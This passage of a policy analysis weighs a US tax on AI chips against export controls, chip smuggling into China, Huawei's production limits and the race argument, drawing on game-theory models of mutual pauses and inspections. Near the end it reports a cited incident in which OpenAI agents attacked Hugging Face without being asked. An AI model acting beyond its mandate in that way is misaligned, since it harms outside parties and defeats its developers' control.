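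The same rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025 and no administration enforced. The Diffusion Rule would have required licences for AI chips worldwide, with quantity limits that varied by country. It would have prevented more leakage from a US chip tax than the current controls do, because it would have restricted chips diverted to many countries besides China.

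If the new rule stopped all rental by Chinese companies, it would set them back about 2.2 months, as much as a 20% cut would set back US companies. Such a rule could therefore offset all the relative compute the US would lose from a moderate tax. The effect will probably be smaller, because BIS may grant many of the licences and some of the rented chips run recommender systems.

The rule may also have a weak legal basis. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise cloud companies that providing computing power was not subject to its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have expanded its authority to cover such services. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. A company that lost a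 large Chinese customer could argue that BIS had asked Congress for this power because it did not have it.

BIS maintains that it already had some of this power. Holland & Knight report its position that existing controls covered chips in a data centre where a Chinese company used more than half of the compute, and that companies in breach should report themselves. BIS said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, which WilmerHale interpret as a sign of disagreement between departments. The rule was still in force on 1 December 2026, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

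### How many chips reach China illegally

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is roughly a third of all the compute in China at the time. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

Epoch based this figure on two estimates. The first starts from chips that prosecutors or journalists say left legitimate supply chains, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch lowers this total because some allegations may be wrong and some chips may never have reached China. It then raises the total to 530,000 by assuming that investigators have found only about a quarter of the trade, although the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

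The other method starts from the black market inside China. Epoch multiplies the number of sellers, which it puts between 38 and 150 for 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, which could be 200 or 12,000. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports and gets 700,000 chips. It combines the two estimates, giving more weight to the one based on specific cases.

The rough agreement between the two methods is reassuring, but both depend heavily on guesses. Two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged diversion in Epoch's list. In one, US prosecutors have indicted employees of the server maker Supermicro for allegedly diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, though the only amount they explicitly say reached China is $510 million. In the other, Bloomberg's reporting suggests that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed has tens of thousands fewer chips in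 its Malaysian data centres than it imported. Epoch's range for Megaspeed begins at zero because the missing chips might not have gone to China.

Chinese and Malaysian records of server trade differ by $3.2 billion, which Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling on the scale it estimates. At the value per H100-equivalent in the Supermicro case, that would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, more than a quarter of Epoch's central estimate. The discrepancy isn't fully independent evidence, because the alleged Supermicro shipments also went through Malaysia, according to Feith. C4ADS (2026) found further diversion in six months of government records and says its count is almost certainly too low.

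Earlier estimates are somewhat lower but overlap with Epoch's. An analyst at ChinaTalk, building on a CNAS study, put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's annual estimates suggest that the trade grew from 159,000 in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Part of the increase came from the temporary H20 ban, which gave Chinese companies more reason to buy illegally.

### Whether a home tax would increase smuggling

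CNAS (2023) predicted that opportunities to divert controlled chips would increase as the number of those chips worldwide grew. A US chip tax would also increase these opportunities, because it would leave more chips in countries from which they could be diverted to China.

In the table, adding the tax to the control increases purchases outside the United States and China by 15%. If smugglers kept diverting the same share of those chips, smuggling would also rise by 15%. Based on Epoch's central estimate for 2025, that would be an extra 72,000 H100-equivalents a year. China would then get about 1.07 million instead of 1 million, and the US-to-China ratio with both policies in place would be 6.2 instead of 6.6. The additional smuggling would bring China about three weeks closer to the US level of compute.

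This could be an underestimate if most of the extra chips go to countries with weak enforcement. The November rule reduces that risk by requiring licences in five of the most likely places. Lower prices probably wouldn't encourage smugglers much. The tax in the example lowers the price outside the United States by about 13%, but Epoch reports that smuggled chips may already sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Smugglers with that markup don't need a discount and are more likely to be short of willing suppliers.

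(The black-market price also shows how much more the control costs Chinese buyers than the tax would cost US ones. Someone in Shenzhen who buys a smuggled chip pays the equivalent of a 50% to 100% tax, while a US laboratory would pay at most 25%.)

A chip tax could increase legal sales to China more than it increases smuggling. A bill before Congress, the GAIN AI Act, would require companies to offer advanced chips to US businesses before exporting them to China. A heavy chip tax would lead some US businesses to decline, and the seller could then apply to export those chips. If Congress passed both measures, it would also need to set a fixed limit on sales to China, or the tax would weaken the export control.

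### The government's interest in selling

The United States collects its 25% duty on China-bound H200s only if it lets Nvidia sell them, so the duty gives it a financial reason to approve sales.

A levy that raises the most money requires a substantial number of sales. Suppose China would buy Q chips with no levy, that its purchases fall steadily as the levy per chip, t, increases, and that they reach zero when the levy is T. Then:

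revenue = t × Q × (1 − t/T)

Revenue is largest when t is half of T, so a government trying to raise as much money as possible would let China buy half of Q, the number of chips it would buy without the tax. A government concerned only with its lead in AI would let China buy none.

If China bought 500,000 H200s at $25,000 each, the US government would collect about $3.1 billion in duty. That is less than 0.1% of the more than $5 trillion it takes in each year, so it probably wouldn't change a president's mind about China. But it is large compared with what the government spends on enforcement. Mayer Brown reported in January that BIS was due to receive at least $10 million to enforce its restrictions on who may use advanced AI chips and for what. The duty on 1,600 H200s would raise $10 million.

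Nvidia has a larger interest in the sales than the government does, since its revenue from each one is four times the duty. A president who wants to approve sales for other reasons can present the duty as a benefit to taxpayers, which is easier to defend than a concession to Nvidia. A domestic chip tax would strengthen this argument, because if it led US companies to buy fewer chips, the government could recover some of the lost revenue by permitting sales to China.

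So far there is little evidence that revenue has influenced licensing. If China had received no H200s by April, the government had earned nothing from their delivery. Congress could also reduce the conflict by giving the president less discretion. The AI OVERWATCH Act, another pending bill, would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress 30 days before licensing advanced AI chips for China, so that Congress could object to a sale regardless of the duty it would bring in.

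### Whether the controls could support a tax

The argument that controls make a one-country tax workable depends mainly on the difference between the ratios in the table. With controls, the United States could give up 8% of its compute and still have more than six times as much as China. Feith argues that the existing controls are effective, noting that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described a shortage of advanced chips as a major constraint. Companies also wouldn't pay a large premium for smuggled chips if they could easily buy enough legally.

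American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* is less optimistic, concluding that the current controls can slow China but not stop it. It cites smuggling, the use of subsidiaries and middlemen, weaker rules in allied countries, and China's progress despite limited compute. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated export controls through a committee called CoCom, which delayed their adversaries' access to technology but did not prevent it.

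That is a serious objection to relying on controls to keep China permanently behind, but a less serious one to a chip tax, which also only causes a delay. Whether the tax makes the United States lose its lead depends on how much *additional* compute reaches China because of it. If smugglers moved 480,000 H100-equivalents a year with or without the tax, the smuggling would narrow the US lead, but the tax wouldn't narrow it further by increasing smuggling. In the example above, the additional smuggling is only about an eighth of the compute that the United States gives up.

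Chip controls don't address distillation, because it depends on access to US models. The American Action Forum reports that in 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's most advanced models because of their cyber capabilities. Such restrictions could also make distillation harder.

A bigger problem is that controls can change much faster than a tax law. The rules on the H20, the H200 and rented chips all changed between April 2025 and November 2026. Feith says suspending the Diffusion Rule without a replacement apparently allowed Chinese companies' subsidiaries in Malaysia and Singapore to buy Blackwells for months, until BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026. He also says the administration shelved a rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies after the Chinese government threatened retaliation.

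If a president relaxed the controls in a trade deal while a chip tax remained in force, US compute would fall relative to China's, from the level in the bottom row of the table towards the "tax only" level, which is less than twice China's. Congress could guard against this by writing limits on chip sales to China into the tax law, and suspending the tax if the executive branch allowed sales above those limits.

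## China's own chips as a substitute for taxed ones

US and allied taxes and export controls don't apply to AI chips that Chinese companies make and sell in China. If China could make enough of them, its developers could continue as before, no matter how heavily other governments taxed other chips.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI compute that China produces itself. Huawei, a telecoms and electronics company, designs the Ascend series of AI chips. SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes the processors for the newest Ascend chips, and CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, is beginning to produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

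### Huawei's output in 2026

In its 2026 study of Huawei, Epoch AI expects the company's 2026 chip output to have a little under 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips with an average performance of about 0.6 H100-equivalents, for a total of 880,000 H100-equivalents. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips with an average of about 3.9, for a total of 23 million H100-equivalents. At the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty ranges, Huawei's share is still only 6% of Nvidia's total.

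Epoch reached 1.5 million by working out how many chips each source of memory could support:

| Chip | Memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, more plentiful memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled before US controls or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The Wall Street Journal reported the same total as Huawei's own expectation. The smuggling figures are the weakest part, since Epoch inferred them from unexplained jumps in two memory distributors' revenue and calls them highly speculative.

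If Huawei accounts for 80% of China's own production, adding other Chinese designers such as Cambricon brings the total to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. A tax by the United States and its allies could also cover more than Nvidia's chips. If Nvidia's share of new compute is about the same as its share of existing compute, a little over 60%, Chinese-made chips provide roughly 3% of the world's new compute in 2026, and the tax would not cover them.

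Huawei's 2026 output is still about half the compute that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, so a laboratory that got most of it could train very large models. It is less clear whether the chips can handle that training. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's own data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI.

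### Memory now, chip performance later

Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, mostly from Samsung, before US controls took effect at the end of 2024. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggling and on Chinese factories.

With Chinese HBM alone, Epoch projects that Huawei's output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's or less through 2028. The gap between the two companies is the product of two ratios:

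output gap = (ratio of usable memory) × (ratio of compute per gigabyte of memory)

In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and its chips do 2.7 times as much computing with each gigabyte, so the gap in total computing power is nearly 200-fold. By 2028 the memory ratio falls to 11 in Epoch's projection, which assumes that CXMT more than triples the number of silicon wafers it uses for HBM and wastes fewer of them. But Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte rises to 9-fold, which leaves a total gap of about 100-fold, or roughly 1 million H100-equivalents for Huawei against nearly 100 million for Nvidia.

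The second ratio rises because SMIC can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chip fits 224 million. Huawei can compensate by making bigger processors or putting more of them in a package, but a bigger processor is more likely to contain a defect. Huawei also plans to stack layers of circuitry, but not in an Ascend chip until 2030. Nvidia will probably do the same in 2028, with denser layers.

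These projections are uncertain, but even at the extremes of Epoch's ranges, Nvidia makes more than 20 times as much compute as Huawei could with Chinese HBM. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied to it in 2028, which would cost over $40 billion, its output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's. Huawei's share is higher, at 1.4% in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028, when Epoch counts memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip reads its memory) instead of arithmetic.

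Huawei has since brought its plans forward. In September 2026 it announced that the first version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, would launch in the first quarter of 2027. The second version is due in the third quarter, according to The Indian Express' *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) puts the series three quarters ahead of schedule, with double the performance. Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) reports that the company admitted at the same event that supply couldn't keep up. Each new chip also carries more memory than the old ones, so while memory is short, doubling the performance of each chip won't double the total computing power Huawei can produce.

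Epoch calculates that Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year by 2030, in an optimistic scenario where China puts 18 times as many wafers into HBM as at the end of 2026. That would be up to 20 times Huawei's present output, but less than a fifth of what Nvidia might make in 2028. Epoch describes this calculation as far rougher than its others.

### Why other estimates are higher

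Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that China's foundries could produce over 5 million Ascend 910C processors in 2026 if memory supply were not a constraint. Epoch's totals imply that each 910C is equivalent to about 0.8 H100s, so 5 million would equal about 4 million H100s, or 17% of Nvidia's output.

Patel and colleagues expected Chinese HBM alone to be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 chips, which is close to Epoch's 240,000. Epoch's total is much higher than 300,000 because Huawei found more foreign memory and designed the 950PR to work without HBM. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory unsuitable for leading models.

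In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, used deliberately high estimates of Huawei's production to see whether they would change the result. He assumed Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, but its output still fell from 5% of Nvidia's to 2%, because Nvidia's grew faster. His 2025 figure was four times the US Commerce Department's estimate, and Epoch now thinks it was about right. Low official counts of Chinese chips therefore deserve some suspicion, although correcting this one still leaves Huawei far behind.

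Recent news suggests that Epoch may have been too optimistic about Chinese HBM in 2026. *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report in The Standard, says that CXMT was preparing in October to begin limited production of HBM3E, the type used in many current AI chips. Only 20% to 30% of its output was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) says that no Chinese manufacturer can yet make HBM in volume. If Huawei finished none of the 240,000 chips that depend on Chinese HBM, its output would be about 760,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.3% of Nvidia's.

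Futurum's *Escape Velocity* is more hopeful. It puts China one generation behind in HBM and notes that CXMT plans to make the next type, HBM4, in 2027. But one of Reuters' sources said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3, so China may be further behind than its product names suggest.

### The tax at which Huawei's chips become the better buy

An origin tax, such as a Taiwanese tax at the factory, would raise the price of Nvidia's chips everywhere without raising the price of Huawei's. Wherever both companies sell chips, it would work like a protective tariff for Huawei.

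How high the tax would have to be depends on what the buyer needs. Epoch compares Nvidia's B300, at about $40,000, with the Ascend 950DT, for which it assumes a price of $20,000. The B300 performs 0.34 trillion operations per second for each dollar, and the 950DT 0.10 trillion. If Nvidia passes the whole tax on to buyers, the tax that makes the chips equally good value is:

tax = (B300's performance ÷ 950DT's performance) × (950DT's price ÷ B300's price) − 1

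The B300 does 6.75 times as much arithmetic as the Chinese chip at twice the price. The tax would have to be about 240%, raising the B300's price to around $135,000, for the two chips to offer the same arithmetic per dollar. But the B300 has only twice the memory bandwidth, so the two already offer the same bandwidth per dollar.

Bandwidth matters most when a model is writing an answer, because the chip has to read the model's numbers from memory repeatedly. Reading the user's question takes more arithmetic for each byte read from memory. A small origin tax could therefore shift some purchases for running models towards Huawei, while a buyer who needed arithmetic would stay with Nvidia. The tax could also affect some purchases for training, because most of the compute in reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, is used to run the model, according to Patel and colleagues.

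The result is sensitive to Huawei's price. The Standard reports that Huawei and three other Chinese designers had raised prices by 20% to 50%, as memory became more expensive. If these increases come on top of Epoch's assumed price, Nvidia regains its advantage in bandwidth:

| Price of a 950DT | Tax that equalises arithmetic per dollar | Tax that equalises bandwidth per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 240% | 0% |
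| $24,000 | 305% | 20% |
| $30,000 | 405% | 50% |

The true figures are probably higher, because a chip's price is only part of the cost of using it. Huawei links large numbers of chips to make up for the weaker performance of each one, and its 384-chip system draws nearly four times as much power as Nvidia's comparable system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Huawei's software is also less mature. McGuire cites a finding by DeepSeek researchers that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, although the two chips' specifications are much closer.

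The 25% US duty on H200s for China is far too low to cancel their advantage over the 950DT in arithmetic per dollar. At $25,000, an H200 does about 58% more arithmetic per dollar than a $20,000 950DT, and it would still do about 27% more after the duty.

There are few places where a buyer can choose freely between Nvidia and Huawei. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company's market share in China has fallen to zero, and the Chinese government has told technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations. In December 2025, McGuire found no evidence of any Chinese-owned data centre outside China with a large cluster of AI chips. For now, an origin tax would mostly protect Huawei in markets it has not yet entered.

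### Why Huawei couldn't replace many taxed chips

Even if the tax made Huawei's chips the better buy, Huawei would have few to sell. Tom's Hardware reported in May that Huawei's planned 750,000 Model 950PR chips would fall short of demand from companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and that the chip's price had risen by about 20%.

If an origin tax cut Nvidia's sales by 20%, or 4.6 million H100-equivalents, Huawei would have to make more than six times as many chips as it does now to replace them all. A 50% increase in its output would replace less than a tenth of them. If Huawei sold existing chips to Indonesia instead, Chinese developers would have to do without those chips.

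Higher prices may do little to raise CXMT's output of HBM, because the company already has plenty of money. It made a profit of $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and is building more factories. But it lacks a reliable way of making HBM, and US controls keep it from buying some of the best equipment. If HBM became more profitable, CXMT might convert more of its ordinary memory lines, which use over 90% of its wafers, but it would need new tools to do so. SMIC is also slow to produce processors. JP Morgan estimates that a wafer takes around eight months to become a finished Ascend, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware.

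A temporary origin tax would therefore do little to increase Chinese production, but a permanent one might do more, especially if by 2030 Huawei had 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year to sell and wanted customers abroad.

### Whether restrictions make China self-sufficient sooner

A common argument against restricting chip sales is that it gives Chinese buyers a reason to support their own industry. Companies that can't get or afford Nvidia's chips buy Huawei's, which gives Huawei more money for research and more customers to find the faults in its software. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, says US export policy has "already largely backfired".

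The market figures fit this argument. Nvidia had 66% of China's AI chip market in 2024. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. Morgan Stanley forecasts that China's market will reach $67 billion in 2030 and that Chinese companies will supply 86% of it, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*. DeepSeek designed its V4 model to run well on Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch thinks feedback from Chinese laboratories could make Huawei's software competitive, but says the process has barely begun.

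*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) measured how often developers copied language-model code on GitHub, a site for sharing software, around four US policy announcements. Weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 among developers in China and by 0.012 among those in the United States. This is weak evidence about chips, because the study measured software use and guessed each developer's country from the time of day, and one of the announcements was the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidised US chipmaking. The paper treats the result as an association, but also cites earlier research suggesting that US restrictions encouraged Chinese companies to replace foreign technology.

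Patel and colleagues reply that China wanted to make its own chips before the United States restricted its access to them, and will keep trying no matter what it can buy. Its Five-Year Plan for 2016–2020 already made technological self-reliance a national priority. The government's later reluctance to allow imports of Nvidia's H200 chips suggests that cheaper Nvidia chips might not have changed this policy. However, McGuire thinks its earlier refusal of Nvidia's H20 was a negotiating tactic. Restrictions probably do increase Huawei's sales, but Huawei already sells all it can make, so extra demand does little to raise its output.

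The argument applies only to taxes that raise the price Chinese buyers pay, such as an origin tax, an export tax or the duty on China-bound H200s. An ordinary US import duty or data-centre tax doesn't raise that price. In the earlier example with export controls in place, a 25% US duty reduced the price of chips elsewhere by about 13%. A B300 would then cost about $35,000 abroad and offer about 15% more bandwidth per dollar than a 950DT, which would make it harder for Huawei to win foreign customers.

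An origin tax on finished chips could help Huawei more than export controls do. Both steer customers to Huawei, but the controls also deny its suppliers advanced machines and foreign memory, which the tax would not. Chinese officials cared enough about the memory to ask for looser limits on it in trade talks. If a government dropped the controls on machines and memory when it introduced the tax, Huawei would gain customers and be better able to supply them.

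## The argument that slowing alone gives up the lead

Huawei can't replace many taxed chips soon, but a rival doesn't have to replace them all to overtake a country that slows itself down. According to the race argument, such a country hands its lead to the rival without making the world any safer. Applied to a US chip tax and China, the argument has four premises:

1. The tax slows AI development in the United States.
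2. China does not slow down in response.
3. China therefore catches up or overtakes before AI reaches the stage that decides who holds power.
4. Falling behind costs the United States more than it gains by slowing down.

The argument depends on all four claims, so a supporter of the tax has to refute only one. But refuting the claim that the tax slows US developers would mean admitting that the tax has failed.

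### The dispute over pacing in September 2026

The best-known recent version of the race argument was made in reply to an AI company rather than a tax proposal. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI supported him.

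President Trump rejected the idea the next day. He said the United States was leading China and "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins." He also argued that winning would help address the technology's risks, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted the need for "some guardrails" but didn't want the United States to lose its edge. Leavy's *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026), a commentary in the British magazine *UnHerd*, endorsed Trump's slogan.

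Some of the other objections were not about China. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that Trump called the warnings "a hoax" and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, considers the risks overblown. If they are right, there is no reason to slow down, whatever China does. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, suspected the companies of wanting rules that would hold back newer competitors.

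Among critics of compute taxes, ITIF comes closest to making the race argument. It claims that a US tax would send investment and innovation elsewhere and weaken the US position. The Atlantic Council's concern that broad US chip tariffs would lower prices for Chinese competitors also supports the argument.

### Whether US developers would slow down

A moderate tax might barely slow the leading US laboratories, because they could outbid other buyers for chips or train abroad. Critics who expect the tax to drive US developers overseas can't also assume that it will make them fall behind, unless moving takes a long time.

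Sacks offered another alternative to regulation, telling companies that were afraid of their own models to slow down without asking anyone's permission. But a company that slows down alone may lose to its competitors at home. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories competing for a commercial prize. In the model, going from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months if the laboratories race. It takes 69 months if they follow a common rule that maximises their joint payoff. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, the others also slow down, but not all the way to that pace.

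The 18 months is an assumption, and the 69 depends on a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, so neither number is a forecast. But the incentive problem doesn't depend on either one. A national chip tax comes closer to a common rule than a single company's pledge, because every laboratory that installs chips in the country has to pay it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects that it won't slow the race.

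### Whether China would slow down too

Some of the delay would reach China without any decision in Beijing, because Chinese developers learn from US systems. The Chinese government's own choice is a separate matter, and a simple game shows why it might decide against restraint. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a leader and a follower, here the United States and China, the following payoffs:

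| | China pauses | China advances |
|---|---|---|
| US pauses | 2.5 each | US 0.6, China 3.2 |
| US advances | US 3.2, China 0.6 | 1.0 each |

Both countries prefer a mutual pause to a race, but China does better by advancing whether the United States pauses or advances. The numbers are illustrative, but any payoffs in the same order give the same result. If the United States taxed its own chips unconditionally, China would have no reason in this game to do the same.

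An agreement with inspections can change that. In the game, a country that catches the other cheating early enough resumes its own development, and both then get the race payoff of 1.0. If the chance of catching a cheat is 32%, cheating has an expected payoff of 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than complying. Inspections might therefore deter a government even if about two in three attempts to cheat would still succeed.

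The agreement becomes harder to maintain over time. Both countries keep adding compute during the pause, so a follower that cheated would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months two years later. Inspectors therefore have to work faster, which costs more. In Gan's example, the monitoring is worth its cost to both countries for about 19 months.

One advantage of a tax as an opening offer is that it is public. Officials in Beijing could read the rate in the law and follow US chip imports in customs statistics. Hidden progress is a bigger problem, because China could see from the tax what US laboratories pay for hardware, but not what they have built with it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models competitors who see each other's new capabilities only after a delay. In its model, a longer delay makes it more attractive to break an agreed pace, because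 the cheat can build a larger lead before anyone responds.

Some evidence suggests that restraint can be mutual. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development based partly on their opponent's previous choice. But they were individuals, not governments, and those who were behind, as China is now, chose the unsafe option more often. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest alone could lead two countries to a moratorium. In its model, the loser of a safe race gets a payoff of 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. When W is small, a country gains little by accepting extra danger to win.

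The diplomatic evidence is mixed. In September the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, and the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A hotline could build trust, but it doesn't limit anyone's compute. Xi Jinping dismissed the pacing proposal as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The essay also quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* calling the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI through technological barriers. The proposal included tighter export controls, so Chinese officials might respond differently to a tax that fell only on US buyers. But *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Amodei himself concedes that a verifiable US-China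 limit may not be achievable.

The United States could give China a reason to slow down too by making part of the tax conditional. Congress might set a 25% rate and raise it to 50% only while China observed an equivalent limit that inspectors could check. The higher rate would slow the United States further, and China would lose that benefit if it cheated. An unconditional 50% tax would give up this bargaining power at the start.

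### Whether China would catch up in time

With a US lead of about seven months, a tax that cut US compute by 20% would still leave China behind, even if China didn't slow down. A tax that halved US compute could eliminate the lead.

A follower that relies on copying needs longer to catch up than its distance behind suggests, because it has less to copy as the gap closes. In the simplest version of Gan's model, with a leader that stops completely:

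catch-up time = lead × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

Here u is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research, at the moment the leader stops. With a six-month lead and u at 3.9, catching up takes 12 months. If copying and original research contribute equally, u is 1 and catching up takes 8.3 months.

Gan took the 12-month figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and worked backwards to find how much copying it implied, so the figure is not evidence about China. Gan's more useful result is that a leader can slow down and stay in front, as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower could through its own research. A chip tax slows developers without stopping them, so it might easily leave them above that speed. They would still have less time to react if the rival made an unexpected breakthrough.

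In the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander argues that safety rules would only slightly reduce the US lead. He estimates that the United States has ten times as much compute as China, which he equates to a one-to-two-year lead. The main US safety bills would require companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models can help with mass-casualty attacks. He guesses that the tests would cost a company $25 million, compared with $25–75 billion to train a future model. Including staff and delay, he puts the full burden at about 1% of training costs, and adds perhaps another 1% for later demands such as outside audits. On these figures, the US compute advantage would fall from tenfold to about 9.8-fold.

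That arithmetic works for cheap safety rules, but a tax has to be expensive to slow anybody down. The table applies Alexander's starting point to larger cuts, with the time calculated at 3.3-fold yearly growth in compute:

| Change | US advantage in compute | Compute lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules that cost 2% | 10 → 9.8 | about 6 days |
| Tax that cuts US compute by 20% | 10 → 8 | 2.2 months |
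| Tax that cuts US compute by 50% | 10 → 5 | 7 months |
| Selling China much better chips | 10 → about 2 | 16 months |

Halving US compute gives up about 35 times as much of the lead as the safety rules do. Alexander says the threat from China would be a relevant objection to rules strong enough to slow US AI substantially, especially once China had solved its chip shortage.

The United States also has less time to spare than its tenfold advantage in compute suggests. Compute that grows 3.3-fold a year takes about 23 months to increase tenfold, but Chinese models are only about seven months behind, because their developers copy ideas and train on US models' outputs. A tax would use up that seven-month lead.

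The last row of the table is more helpful to supporters of a tax. It uses an Institute for Progress estimate, cited by Astral Codex Ten, of how new compute would change if the United States let China buy much better chips. Those sales would shrink the US compute lead about seven times as much as the 20% cut would. Alexander complains that Sacks and others oppose safety rules on China grounds while supporting chip sales to China. The same complaint would apply to anyone who supported those sales while using the race argument against a moderate tax.

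### What falling behind would cost

If China won the AI race, its government could use AI for military or political power, which could harm the United States even if the AI did exactly what its owners wanted. An AI that escaped its developers' control could do harm whichever country it was built in. Slowing down reduces the risk of losing control of an AI but risks a Chinese victory.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts both harms on one scale. A country values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the country doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers the rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

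Suppose that developers have an 80% chance of avoiding disaster without a tax, and that the United States has a 90% chance of finishing first. Suppose the tax raises the chance of avoiding disaster to 85% but lowers the chance of finishing first to 70%. If both countries are equally careful, the expected value for the United States is:

value = chance of avoiding disaster × (1 − e × chance that China wins)

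The tax raises this value from 0.78 to 0.80 when e is 0.2, leaves it unchanged when e is about 0.29, and lowers it from 0.76 to 0.72 when e is 0.5. These numbers are invented, but they show that two people could agree about everything the tax would do and still disagree about whether to adopt it.

Many people who make the race argument seem to assume a high e without defending it. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long. He doubts that a small advantage in models would bring military domination, because military power also depends on manufacturing, energy and alliances. He also sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control AI that became powerful enough to outweigh those factors.

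US companies lead in AI but have still lost control of their systems. Amodei's essay cites an incident in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack. He says similar but less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including his own.

The race itself can add to this danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would leave less time to make AI safe, divert money from safety research and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate. Officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they thought they would otherwise fall behind.

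The best reply is that a Chinese winner might be less careful, so being overtaken would increase both harms. Gan assumes that the follower builds up safety knowledge at half the leader's rate. Even so, in his example a 12-month pause by the leader alone cuts the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%, compared with 27% for a mutual pause. But this assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other's programme, perhaps by using its AI for defence. If both programmes continue to the end, even a two-year mutual pause leaves the risk at 79%. The value of slowing down alone therefore depends heavily on whether a careful winner could protect everyone from the other country's less careful programme.

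### How a smaller lead could make AI less safe

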